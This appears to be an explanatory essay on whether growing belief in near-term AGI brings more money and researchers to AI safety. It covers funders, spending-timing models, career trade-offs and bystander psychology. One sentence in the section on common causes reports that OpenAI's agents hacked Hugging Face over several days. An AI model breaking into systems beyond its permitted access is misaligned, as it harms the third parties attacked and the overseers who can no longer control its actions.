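# Will growing public belief in near-term AGI bring more money and people to AI safety research?

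## What the question asks, and who pays for AI safety research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. More people now expect AGI within a few years. Whether this brings safety research more money and recruits depends on who holds the belief, what they do about it, and whether anyone can use the money or time they offer.

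Experts disagree about what counts as AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, scoring them from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists other definitions, including ones based on $100 billion in profits and on 10% growth in the world economy. It also describes "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some funders plan around that term instead.

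A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. The wording of the question can shift the answer by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a system that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it around 2050 if it came at all. The same expert could consistently give a much earlier date for a looser definition.

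The best-known branch of AI safety research is alignment, which the UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend. Other safety researchers study how models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities, or work out what rules governments should adopt. Safety research does not include capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable.

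### Where the money comes from

Philanthropic foundations, AI companies, governments and small donors all pay for this work, in very unequal amounts.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running list of funders whose figures are often best guesses from public information. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, some of it counted twice because one funder passes money to another. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about $1 billion. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so a decision by this couple can outweigh everyone else on the list. The other foundations are far smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had aimed to move $200 million in 2026, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned up to $100 million across all its causes.

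AI companies pay their own safety teams, and outsiders have to estimate how large those teams are. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the teams' members might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Companies also fund outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety giving at nothing in 2025 and about $250 million in 2026, though by November 1 the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

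Governments employ and fund researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and offers grants of up to £1 million through its Alignment Project. That fund has over £27 million for some 60 projects from public bodies, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

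Small donors have limited options. Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's advisory service is for donors giving at least $1 million. Someone with $500 can give directly to a nonprofit, through the Transformative AI Fund, or on Manifund's website, where anyone can fund a public proposal. Large and small donors together gave about $7 million through Manifund's site in the first ten months of 2026. Even if many worried citizens began donating, the field's total funding would barely change unless some of them were very rich.

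A single organisation often receives money from several of these sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its 2025 backers included Coefficient Giving, two other philanthropies, a university research centre and a fund supported by AI companies.

### Where the people work

A researcher can join a company's safety team, a nonprofit, a university group or a government institute. Newcomers often start with a course or fellowship, and philanthropy pays for much of this. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching careers into AI safety or the prevention of biological threats. Kairos, which supports university groups among other things, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Efforts to bring people into a field are called field-building.

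The number of people working on AI safety therefore depends partly on funding. A graduate who decides to work on alignment usually needs a salary from one of the sources above, so if the number of applicants surges without a matching increase in posts, more of them will be turned away.

### From belief to research

For growing belief in near-term AGI to bring more money and people to AI safety research, a chain of steps has to succeed, and each can fail. A person comes to believe that AGI is near, feels urgency, judges that action would help and offers money or labour. An organisation then turns the offer into research.

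*From belief to urgency.* Someone who expects AGI soon may look forward to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts expected AI to have a larger impact than the public did, and more of them expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive (57.5%, against 42.0% of the public). Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they disagreed about how fast it would come. Even people who worry about AI may consider other issues more important. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, relays polling by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but voters ranked AI only 22nd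 of 39 issues in importance.

Someone who is frightened by the prospect of near-term AGI may still not believe that action would help. They may conclude that it is too late, or that the AI companies have the problem under control. Short timelines can also discourage some kinds of work. A five-year doctorate looks like a poor plan to someone who expects AGI in three years. But short timelines can also be a reason to fund work sooner. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years.

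People who want to act have options besides safety research. Some give to politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political action committees concerned with AI safety had become a major funding force in the 2026 US midterm campaign. Others leave jobs in AI development. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His resignation removed a worker from capabilities research but did not by itself add one to safety research.

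The step from an offer of money or work to actual research depends on absorption, a field's ability to turn extra money and applicants into useful work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal for applicants to Coefficient Giving, argues that the field is short of grantmakers, the staff who investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. One reader objected that five good organisations, which the reader named, could use an extra $10 million straight away. The reply was that such gaps may exist because an organisation wants other funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at its accounts.

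Both sides of that exchange accept that willing donors and good projects can exist without finding each other. Small projects can also face a shortage of money itself. In a grantmaking.ai round described in Manifund's bulletin, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. The bottleneck also changes over time. Mowshowitz, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

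The losses at each stage compound. If half the people continued at each of the four steps from believing in near-term AGI to contributing to any research, one believer in sixteen would contribute. A poll about AGI measures only how many people hold the initial belief.

### Whose belief, and whose money

"Belief" here refers to the beliefs of three groups, which may not necessarily change together. The public can affect elections, government budgets and small gifts. Experts supply the labour and advise funders. A few large funders decide most of the grants.

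The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked the same people to rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters, people picked for their record of accurate predictions, it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The ratings measure impact, not timelines, but they suggest that the people closest to the subject revised their views while most others hardly changed theirs.

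The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports shorter AI timelines than before and attributes this largely to rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of the tools. These reasons do not include public opinion. If this account is right, the belief that helped to move money was a funder's rather than the public's.

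Giving can also rise because new donors enter the field or because existing donors spend their money sooner. The two are easy to confuse, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows. The fund was long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and its yearly total rose from about $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Tallinn's part of the main 2026 round was $34.1 million, roughly the previous year's total. Nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder with $29 million but was already the largest donor in the field.

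Faster spending gives the organisations that receive it more money now, but may add little over the long run. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz already intend to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, so a grant in 2026 may replace one they would have made in 2030. The earlier grant would still be a gain if AGI arrives in 2029, because the later one would come too late.

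### Why two rising lines prove little

Suppose polls show more belief in near-term AGI each year, and grants grow each year too. A common cause could produce both.

Wealth is the most obvious candidate, because progress in AI both persuades people that AGI is near and makes some safety donors richer. A donor whose fortune has doubled might give more without any change in belief. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who speed up the industry while paying for work on its dangers. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Forbes India put his and his wife's stake at about $500 million, and they have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any gain goes back into philanthropy. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are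 heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of grants to the stock market listings of AI companies.

An incident could also raise public alarm and grants in the same month without either one causing the other. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Public attention to AI climbed afterward, then jumped after a resignation went viral. Shor found that AI gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, helped investigate the hack, and Coefficient Giving mentioned this when it announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood.

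AI progress may also influence funders directly. A funder who watches an AI agent do a week of programming may draw a conclusion that the public reaches two years later, or never. Causation can run from grants to belief, too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays people who make online content about AI safety, so safety funding may have caused some of the public's alarm.

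Timing helps distinguish these explanations, as do cases in which belief changed but donors' wealth did not. Experiments are even better for testing the early steps in the causal chain, because a researcher can change what one group reads about AGI and compare it with a group left alone.

### More dollars or a larger share

Safety funding can grow and still fall relative to spending on AI capabilities. Tuna says "hundreds of billions of dollars" are going into making AI more capable. The $1.85 billion in Manifund's list is less than 1% of even $200 billion, although the list leaves out the companies' own safety teams and most government money. If safety spending doubled while capabilities spending tripled, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would fall by a third.

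Nobody has a good measure of how much of AI companies' research is safety research. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts the companies' publications and warns that the count may have little to do with their real effort. Some work is also both safety and capabilities research. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* rejects a sharp line between the two, arguing that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. The argument has some force, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, because it would let the company count the same salary as spending on both.

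Total spending on safety research is the better guide if safety is a fairly fixed set of scientific questions, because more money then brings the answers closer regardless of what the industry spends elsewhere. If each new and stronger system creates more safety work, research has to keep pace with capabilities, and safety's share of spending is the better guide.

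## The view that a nearer AGI brings more money and people

Most AI safety research has to be finished before AGI arrives, or very soon after. People who think short timelines help the field start from this deadline. If it moves from 2050 to 2030, a foundation that planned to spread its grants over decades should make them now, and a student who planned years of study should look for a job.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for shareholders in AI companies who plan to donate some of their wealth, argues that good projects lack money today. An organisation that receives a grant now can hire and grow, which lets it use more money later, so an early gift compounds much as an investment does. The essay also predicts new funding as AI becomes more powerful, since rich people outside the field may begin to give and governments may spend more. It cites the billionaire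 investor Paul Tudor Jones, who had begun to talk publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and the press, and that late money is a poor substitute for those years.

The claim that existing donors will give faster is much better developed than the claim that new donors will appear, partly because simple arithmetic supports it.

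### A donor with $100 million

In a simple model, a donor has set aside $100 million for AI safety. AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any given year, so the expected wait is 1/h years. Any money left when it arrives is worthless. The value of a year's grants is logarithmic in their size, so going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million. The model initially excludes investment returns. The best plan follows from these assumptions in four steps.

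1. Grants count only if they come before AGI. This year's grants are sure to count, and grants t years from now count with probability (1 − h)ᵗ.
2. With logarithmic value, the last dollar in a yearly budget of x is worth 1/x. The last dollar planned for year t is therefore worth (1 − h)ᵗ/xₜ on average.
3. In the best plan this figure is equal in every year, because otherwise the donor could gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. So xₜ = x₀(1 − h)ᵗ, and the budget shrinks by a fraction h each year.
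4. All the budgets together must come to $100 million. They add up to x₀/h, so the first year's budget is h × $100 million.

The fund shrinks at the same rate as the budget, so the donor spends a share h of whatever remains each year. If the expected wait is 30 years, that share is 3.3%, or $3.3 million in the first year. If the wait is 5 years, it is 20%, or $20 million, which is six times as much even though the donor is no richer or more generous. Over the first five years, the donor gives a total of $15.6 million with the 30-year wait and $67.2 million with the 5-year wait.

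Investment returns don't affect what share of the fund to spend each year. If the fund grows by 10% a year, a dollar held back becomes $1.10, but next year's budget is also 10% larger, so each dollar does proportionally less good. If value is logarithmic in spending, the two effects cancel exactly.

If AGI does not arrive, the donor who gave faster because they expected it in 5 years would give less from the eleventh year onward than the donor who expected it in 30. Organisations that grew on the early grants would have to shrink or find other funders.

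The model leaves out a good deal, including the time research takes. A grant made a few months before AGI may achieve nothing, which is a reason to give even earlier. The model also treats each year's grants separately, but researchers can still use a result from 2027 in 2035, and it may make their later work cheaper. This too usually favours early spending.

The result depends most on the assumption that money is worthless after AGI. Suppose instead that doubling the fund left over when AGI arrives is worth B times as much as doubling one year's grants. By the same reasoning, the best share to spend each year is 1/(expected wait in years + B). If B is 10, the donor should spend 2.5% a year when the expected wait is 30 years and 6.7% when it is 5. The shorter timeline multiplies spending by 2.7 instead of 6. A donor who hopes to do most of their good after AGI has a very large B, and should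 hardly change their spending in response to timelines.

### What fuller models recommend

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed. If AGI arrives before they have paid for enough, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone survives and the leftover money still has value.

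In Dickens's model, if the median AGI date is around 2050, the best plan peaks at spending about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is only a decade away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still has not come. The simple model gives a fairly close figure of 6.7% for a ten-year median, because a constant yearly chance of AGI with that median means an average wait of about 15 years. Dickens's figure would probably be higher if the model gave no value to leftover money. In an earlier version that gave it none, the best plan was to spend much more each decade and, under some conditions, everything at once.

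Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached much higher rates. They treated all the field's donors as one funder with about $4 billion, who buys research and influence over how companies develop AI. Together these make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: early preparation barely helps, then each addition helps a lot, then the gains tail off. Their best plans for the years to 2030 spend roughly these shares of the fund each year:

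| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% at the time. The rates are high partly because influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought only 60% of the influence it would have bought in 2015, and that this figure would eventually fall to 2%. Another reason is that money left after AGI has no value in the model.

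How much spending responds to AGI timelines depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If it is hard, moving the median AGI date from 2050 to 2030 multiplies spending by seven, but if it is easy, spending does not even double. With a hard problem and a 2050 median, the best spending plan improves the chance of success by less than 2% compared with spending a steady 4% a year. The improvement is 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median.

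These percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 adjustable settings, and Cook admitted spending as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. If AGI is about a decade away or less, Dickens recommends a rate of 5%, while Cook and Corlouer recommend at least 25%. In each model, though, a donor who comes to expect AGI sooner should spend faster.

They describe what donors should do, which may be quite different from what donors actually do. Cook and Corlouer already saw a shortage of grantmaking staff in 2022, and a foundation with too few grantmaking staff can accept the whole argument and still spend 3%.

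### When a short timeline is a reason to save

The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that AGI may be close but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about money. He argues that investments in AI could earn enormous returns before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Donors could later spend the proceeds on AI systems that do the work of human researchers. In a 2026 draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029.

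*Contra MacAskill on saving money* puts the figure at 30–50%. Its main objection is that other donors hold AI shares too. For example, a donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding might wait until it grows to $10 billion. By then, other donors' funding will have grown too, perhaps to $1 trillion a year, which would reduce the donor's share from half to about 1%. It also argues that donors probably can't go from small gifts to huge ones overnight, since organisations need time to find out what works.

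In the simple model, a donor with a five-year expected wait spends 49% of the fund in the first three years, close to the top of the critics' range. MacAskill's 5% makes sense only if money keeps much of its value during and after the arrival of AGI. Mowshowitz argued that by then people will be dead, the outcome will already be lost, or funding will be abundant. A commenter on the essay, responding to him, traced the disagreement to MacAskill's moral view that even if humanity survives, some futures are far better than others, so there would still be a great deal worth funding.

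Donors may also wait because they expect to know more next year. A reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* illustrated this with invented numbers. If a dollar given to a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 given to it in a year, waiting makes sense only if the donor's investments return more than 70%. But the donor might find a better project in the meantime, and in the example that possibility lowers the required return to 40%. For a real donor, the size of the reduction depends on how likely they are to find a better project.

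### The prediction that more people would come

Funders can spend faster only if there are people to fund. Two Oxford researchers wrote about this a decade ago, when few people worked on AI safety, and both expected more people to join the field.

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord examined when people should work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. He argued that someone working decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it. Specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting people early could be worth ten times as much as recruiting them later. Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Ord suggested that career advice might therefore shift over the coming decades, from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources such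 as money and influence, to specialist technical work. By this reasoning, if AGI is 20 years closer, the time for technical work also comes sooner.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to start some of that technical work at once. It compares AI that comes within 20 years ("soon") with AI that comes in the five decades after that ("later"). If AI comes later, the safety problem "may receive many times as much work", because there will be more time and the world will be richer. Extra work achieves less when many other people are doing it, so an hour spent preparing for AI that comes soon could achieve more than an hour spent preparing for AI that comes later.

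The comparison multiplies three ratios: how likely AI soon is relative to AI later, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much more total work the later problem will get. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so an hour aimed at AI soon was worth about three times as much, even though AI later seemed between four and five times as likely. This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that early work attracts more work in proportion, work on the later problem came out about 50% more valuable. At most eight people gave each estimate, and their answers for the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30.

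Cotton-Barratt expected more people to join AI safety mainly because the field would have more years to recruit them before AGI. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Ord predicted that a change in belief about timelines would bring them in. If forecasters move AGI from 2050 to 2030, the field loses 20 years to recruit. The number of safety researchers has grown quickly since 2015, as both would have expected, but it might have done so even if nobody's timeline had changed.

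In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how much good a person can do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is. The usual argument for concentrating on the earliest date is that fewer people are preparing for it and the danger of AI seizing control is greater. But Forethought points out that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace, from 2027 to 2035, would multiply the movement's resources by between two and six.

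Two contributors to the note also estimated how good the future would be if people kept control. For each date, they guessed the chances of avoiding dictatorship, war and other disasters, and multiplied them. The 2035 future came out 30–50% more valuable than the 2027 one, mostly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. They describe many of these numbers as "illegible guesses" and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

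Which timeline to plan for depends on what a person can contribute. Researchers who already know the field can start immediately, and Forethought thinks they should probably concentrate on the short timeline. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because the field could not use tens of billions of dollars well in only two years. So a belief that AGI is very near may be a better reason to change jobs than to spend all of a foundation's money.

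### Careers under a deadline

The donor's arithmetic also applies to careers. Suppose someone can start safety work now or train first, that AGI again has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and that safety work loses its value once it does. A five-year doctorate is then worthwhile only if it makes up for the chance that AGI comes before graduation. The graduate has to be about 18% more effective than someone who started straight away if the expected wait for AGI is 30 years, and three times as effective if it is 5 years. With the 5-year wait, a three-month course has to make someone only 6% more effective.

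This understates the value of doctorates, since many students do useful research before they finish. But it shows why people who expect AGI soon favour quick routes into the field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with the charity in May 2026 that people can get into many policy and government roles within a couple of months. Organisations also need managers, accountants and people who can deal with the press. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, summarises Todd's plan for switching careers as reading 11 key texts, taking a BlueDot course, asking staff at target organisations what would make someone a strong candidate in three months, and producing a piece of work to show employers.

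Todd does not think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, though. A student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, and someone who spends ten years rising through government might end up able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. By the arithmetic above, with an expected wait of 5 years, ten years of preparation must make a person 9.3 times as effective to be worthwhile. Todd's lower figure is slightly higher than that, even though there is an 89% chance that AGI arrives before the ten years are up. But most people who enter government never become that influential, so the plan is less promising than these figures suggest.

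As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest plausible one, because people become more able to help over time but each contribution is worth less as the field gets more crowded. He advises younger people to lean towards later dates. Established people gain less from further preparation and can concentrate on the next few years. A short timeline should therefore bring in experienced workers faster than students, who make up much of the audience for career advice.

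In 2025, 80,000 Hours also announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had still advised people on others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives AGI's likely timing, within a decade, as a main reason. Five years earlier, most of the charity's staff would have predicted a much later date. The charity planned to do more headhunting, raise the bar for listing unrelated jobs, and do little or no research into careers in other fields. Some of the people this brings to AI safety would otherwise have worked on problems such as nuclear war.

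According to a footnote, the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026. 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept its strategy. Short timelines may help to push an organisation into AI safety, and it may stay there even if its timelines lengthen slightly.

### Where new donors would come from

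The spending models don't explain where new donors come from, because they begin with a donor who has already set money aside for AI safety. Multiplying the value of every safety grant by ten, or by a thousandth, leaves the best share to spend each year at h, so how much the donor cares doesn't affect the answer. A new donor has to decide that AI safety matters more than a hospital, a university or a larger house, and knowing when AGI will arrive is not enough to decide that.

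*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimates that the field was spending a few per cent of its supporters' wealth each year, partly because much of that wealth was in shares they could not easily sell. Giving could therefore rise substantially without any new donors. It can also rise without any change in timelines. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Kaufman considered dipping into savings to give more than the usual 50%, because Anthropic employees might soon have billions to give, after which each of Kaufman's own dollars would matter less.

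There is little evidence that public alarm brings in wealthy new donors. One reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* had expected a surge of donor interest after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but had not seen one. Another replied that such interest takes time to develop, and that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, had hidden growth already under way. The second reader offered to bet that donors with much more money would be interested within two years.

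Newcomers may also arrive too late to help. *We need unhobbled donors* warns that if AGI arrives soon, new funders may not be ready to give before the critical period. It concludes that existing donors must act early because only they can.

Belief in near-term AGI may lead committed donors to spend faster, but it could lead people with ordinary incomes to give less. Simon Newstead suggests that they may keep their money because they worry about losing their jobs or want to invest in AI companies before share prices rise. Newstead's evidence is only anecdotal, but the reasoning is plausible.

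## The view that public belief changes little

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a public talk at Harvard on whether AI could destroy humanity changed its audience's views. The median estimate of the danger, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards 96% of respondents said it should be a global priority, and the people who had known least about the subject changed their views most. These are large changes of opinion, but answering a survey doesn't require anyone to give money or change jobs. Sceptics offer several reasons why people might believe that AGI is near and carry on as before.

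### Waiting for other people to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat in the room and pretended not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it in a group as alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of such groups (1 − 0.25³).

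Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this result to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his reading, the students did not want to look frightened, so each tried to appear calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

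Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people can always argue about what a new achievement means. When a computer won at chess, many concluded that chess had been easier than it looked. Even insiders misjudge how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has since passed many of the tests people once proposed as signs of AGI, including Go and the Turing test, without general agreement that AGI was imminent.

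The essay also describes giving in MIRI's early years. People who had given the previous year tended to give again, while those who had planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" a year later. Yudkowsky began advising students who meant to donate later in life to give about $5 every three months, so they would not get used to putting it off. This is one fundraiser's recollection, without figures, but it concerns people who already cared about the problem.

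Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, agrees that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that people who leave when an alarm rings often do so because someone in authority insists or the noise is unbearable.

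The lack of a fire alarm for AGI matters less if even fires have no reliable alarm. Grace thinks concern usually spreads by small steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person says yes, and a third goes to look. Worry about recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew until researchers held a conference on its risks at Asilomar, California. Other scientists objected until the end. On this account, fear of embarrassment slows the response to AI but doesn't stop it. People can speed up the response by voicing their own worries, talking in small groups and publishing surveys that others can cite. Grace still suspects the response to AI will come too late.

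Later research on bystanders also gives some grounds for optimism. A meta-analysis described in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* found that the presence of others does not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can encourage them. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of the public fights and other aggressive incidents that researchers studied in security footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. But a street fight is easy to recognise, while progress towards AGI is more ambiguous. Latané and Darley found that people were slow to act when the signs of danger were ambiguous, such as smoke that might be steam.

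Yudkowsky argues that if everyone came to know that AGI was near, alignment would probably no longer be neglected, though the help would come late. So a rise in private belief may change little until people notice how many others share it.

### Leaving it to others

Even someone who isn't embarrassed to act may hope that others will do so instead, because safety research is a public good. If it prevents a catastrophe, it protects everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it.

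Suppose that doubling the field's funding of roughly $1.85 billion a year would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, and that every extra dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 gift would then cut the chance by about 5 in a billion, which is worth about 5 cents to a donor who values their own life at $10 million. A $1 billion gift would cut it by about half a percentage point, which is worth $54 million to a donor who would pay a $10 billion fortune to avoid certain death. Self-interest alone is therefore a poor reason to fund safety research, even for a billionaire.

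The best reply is that donors care about other people. Across 8 billion people, the same $1,000 saves about 43 lives on average, so a donor who values a stranger's life at even 1/400,000 of their own should make the gift. The one-percentage-point effect is made up, but if the true effect were a hundred times smaller, valuing a stranger's life at 1/4,000 of their own would still be enough.

A donor who cares about strangers may still think that someone else will pay. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, by Darley and Latané, describes another experiment from 1968, in which participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report it. They could not see one another,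 so the delay cannot have come from seeing calm faces, which may have misled the students in the smoky room. This suggests that each person who believes in near-term AGI may feel less responsible for AI safety as the belief spreads. A small donor who knows how much Coefficient Giving spends has even more reason to leave the funding to others.

The excuse is weaker where large funders leave gaps, either by choice or because they lack staff. A small donor who looks for neglected projects can still pay for work that would not otherwise happen.

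Newstead's worry that people with ordinary incomes will save instead of giving makes most sense if they expect AGI to destroy wages but leave property intact. They would then have a strong reason to build up savings now, and giving to charity would leave them less to save.

But other beliefs about AGI favour saving less. A person who expects to be far richer in five years, or dead, has little use for a larger pension. If they spend more today, some of the extra might go to charity, but it might equally go on holidays. How much someone saves therefore depends on whether they expect AGI to leave them unemployed, rich or dead, as well as on how soon they expect it, and their giving is even harder to predict.

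### Fear without a remedy

People who feel personally threatened may still avoid the subject. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a theory of when this happens in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why frightening messages often worked, but not why some backfired. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, sets out how a person responds to such a message under this theory, the extended parallel process model:

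1. The person judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge whether anything can be done. This covers both whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If they feel able to cope, they try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen.
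4. If the threat seems greater than their ability to cope, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the message is manipulating them.

People switch from controlling danger to controlling fear at what Witte calls the critical point. Those who feel very able to cope never reach it and do more as the threat grows, while those who feel helpless reach it at once. People between these extremes do more as the threat grows until they reach the critical point, then suddenly give up.

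A belief that AGI is near can affect both judgements. It makes the threat more personal, because more people alive today would live to face it, but it can also make action look futile. A teacher who learns that AGI may be three years away might conclude that nobody could solve alignment in time, or that the work is only for people with doctorates in machine learning. According to the model, such a person would stop reading about AI, or decide that the companies are exaggerating to sell their products. The same news could lead an experienced programmer to apply for a safety job.

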